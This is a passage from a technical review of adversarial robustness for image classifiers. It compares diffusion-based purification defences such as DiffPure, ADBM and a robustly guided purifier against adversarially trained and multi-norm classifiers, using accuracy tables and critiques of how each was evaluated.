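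| Dataset | Defence | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity training | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ADBM | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| SVHN | L-infinity training | 64.00 | 0.14 | 5.07 |
| SVHN | DiffPure | 39.7 | 46.1 | 63.3 |
| SVHN | ADBM | 47.9 | 51.2 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity training | 50.3 | 3.9 | 23.8 |
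| ImageNet-100 | DiffPure | 22.2 | 55.5 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | ADBM | 25.2 | 58.6 | 61.3 |

Training the purifier on L-infinity attacks raised its robustness by three to eight points against L-infinity attacks, and also by three to five points against L1 and two to three against L2, which it was not trained on. Some of these differences are close to the variation between runs, about two points on CIFAR-10, but all nine are gains. Accuracy on clean images barely changed on the small-image datasets and rose by two points on ImageNet-100.

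This is evidence against the argument from clean training. ADBM learned from a particular attack, so by that argument it should have specialised like the classifiers in the table. Instead, it kept DiffPure's breadth of robustness and added a little. That breadth must come largely from something the two purifiers share, and the obvious candidates are the Gaussian noise and the denoising.

The amount of noise also mattered about as much as the adversarial training. With 130 steps of noise instead of 100, the clean-trained DiffPure scored 47.85% against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, level with ADBM's 47.7%. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 89.84%, about two points below ADBM's, so the fine-tuning still helped. Li and colleagues did not report L1 and L2 scores at the higher noise level.

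Most of the gain depended on training with perturbations that fool a classifier, rather than on longer training alone. When the training perturbations were generated without the classifier, average accuracy over the three norms was 50.1%, compared with 53.5% for the full method and 49.1% for DiffPure. The purifier can also protect classifiers other than the one used to train it. A purifier trained with one WideResNet averaged 52.9% with a smaller WideResNet, compared with 48.8% for DiffPure, and 43.2% with the vision transformer, compared with 39.5% for DiffPure.

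Li and colleagues also tested four attacks without the usual norm bounds on ImageNet-100, all with an attacker who had no knowledge of the purifier. The most informative is NCF (Natural Color Fool), because it recolours parts of a picture, a kind of change missing from DiffPure's earlier evaluations. Against NCF, DiffPure scored 30.1% and ADBM 33.9%, although both labelled more than 77% of clean pictures correctly. One adversarially trained classifier scored only 3.8%. Transferred AutoAttack pictures had done DiffPure no measurable harm, so the kind of change matters a great deal even when the attacker knows nothing about the purifier.

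The other three attacks changed the picture in patches or used a diffusion model to find the change. DiffPure scored between 38.4% and 71.9% against them, and ADBM scored 0.5 to 4.3 points higher. Both purifiers beat the adversarially trained classifiers on all three attacks. These results support purification as a broad defence against attackers who don't expect it, but they provide no evidence about adaptive recolouring.

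### Purifiers with a robust guide

AToP (adversarial training on purification) fine-tunes the whole purifier on adversarial examples while the classifier stays fixed. Its developers applied it to purifiers built on GANs and on autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images. Generating the adversarial examples for diffusion models takes too much computation, because each one requires a pass back through the whole denoising process.

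Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, avoid that cost by leaving the diffusion model alone and adversarially training a second classifier to guide it. They train the guide f to minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ · max D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct labels y on clean images x. The second penalises the largest difference D between the guide's outputs on a clean image and on a perturbed copy x′, and λ, set to 6, balances the two. During purification, the guide steers each denoising step towards images that it classifies confidently and for which its output resembles its output on the received image. Earlier guided purifiers kept the result close to the input and so preserved the perturbation. A robust guide should give a similar output with or without the perturbation, so following it is less likely to bring the perturbation back.

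The table compares the guided purifier with DiffPure on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Attack | t\* | DiffPure | Robustly guided purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.125 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| AutoAttack, L2 1 | 0.125 | 70.9 | 79.6 |
| StAdv, 0.05 | 0.125 | 55.0 | 59.4 |
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.1 | 46.84 | 64.06 |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 0.1 | 79.45 | 85.55 |

DiffPure's first three scores come unchanged from Nie and colleagues' 2022 paper, and its last two match Lee and Kim's re-evaluation. Lin and colleagues therefore used the lower L-infinity figure for the PGD comparison, but their claim about unseen attacks rests on the older figures. They also kept the 2022 settings for their own purifier in the unseen-attack test, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves both columns open to the same doubt. Their purifier's StAdv score needs the most caution, because DiffPure's fell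 to 12.89% under full gradients and Lin and colleagues' PGD tests cover only the two norms.

The PGD results are more impressive. The 17-point gain against L-infinity attacks is much larger than ADBM's and brings the purifier within two points of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in Lin and colleagues' table (66.01%). Robustness to L2 attacks also rose by six points, so here too, training the guide on perturbations did not improve robustness to one norm while reducing it for the other. However, the result is reliable only if the attack's gradient through the guide is accurate. MimicDiffusion, another guided purifier, had looked robust because its evaluation left out that part of the gradient.

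Even if the figures hold, a comparison between guided and unguided purifiers can't separate the diffusion model's contribution from the guide's, because the guide is an adversarially trained classifier that influences every step. Separating them would require measuring the guide's accuracy when it classifies the attacked images on its own. Without that control, the gain is stronger evidence for the value of adversarial training than for the value of a generative model trained on clean data.

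### Adversarial training against several attacks

Both groups compare purifiers with adversarial training that fails against attacks it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues chose only classifiers trained on L-infinity attacks, which made this weakness easy to show, but a defender who expects several types of attack can train on several.

Early results from training classifiers on several attack types at once were discouraging. Lin and colleagues' table includes a network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on all of their attack types. It scored 25.7% against L-infinity attacks, 30.5% against L2 and 40.0% against StAdv. Networks trained on only one of these attacks scored 49.0%, 47.8% and 53.9%, respectively, against the attack they were trained on. Unlike with ADBM, training a classifier on more attack types clearly reduced its robustness to each of these three, roughly halving the L-infinity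 score.

Jiang and Singh (2024) reduced that tradeoff with *RAMP*, which trains a classifier against several norms together. They noticed that a classifier tends to lose robustness to one norm as it learns another. RAMP adds a penalty that keeps the classifier's outputs similar under attacks from the two norms that conflict most, and it combines the weight updates from adversarial training with useful parts of those from ordinary training. Fine-tuning classifiers that were already robust to one norm gave a union accuracy of about 53% on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of 8/255, L2 attacks of 0.5 and L1 attacks of 12. A small network trained from scratch reached about 45%.

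In Li and colleagues' tests, union accuracy is at most 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM. Those tests used a larger L2 budget than RAMP's, but these limits are the accuracies under L-infinity attacks, where the budgets match. The best RAMP classifier is therefore more accurate than both purifiers against an attacker who can choose among the three norms, and the small RAMP classifier is more accurate than DiffPure. The comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differ, and the RAMP classifiers had the advantage of training on the norms in the test. Still, the RAMP result is from 2024, and later multi-norm methods can only have raised the standard a purifier has to meet.

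The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline. The four adversarially trained classifiers in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table can have a union accuracy of at most 12%, and any diffusion purifier looks broadly robust compared with them. "Threat-specific" describes those classifiers well, but it is a poor description of a classifier trained on three norms and a worse one of perceptual adversarial training, which beat DiffPure on StAdv in Chen and colleagues' tests although neither had trained on that attack.
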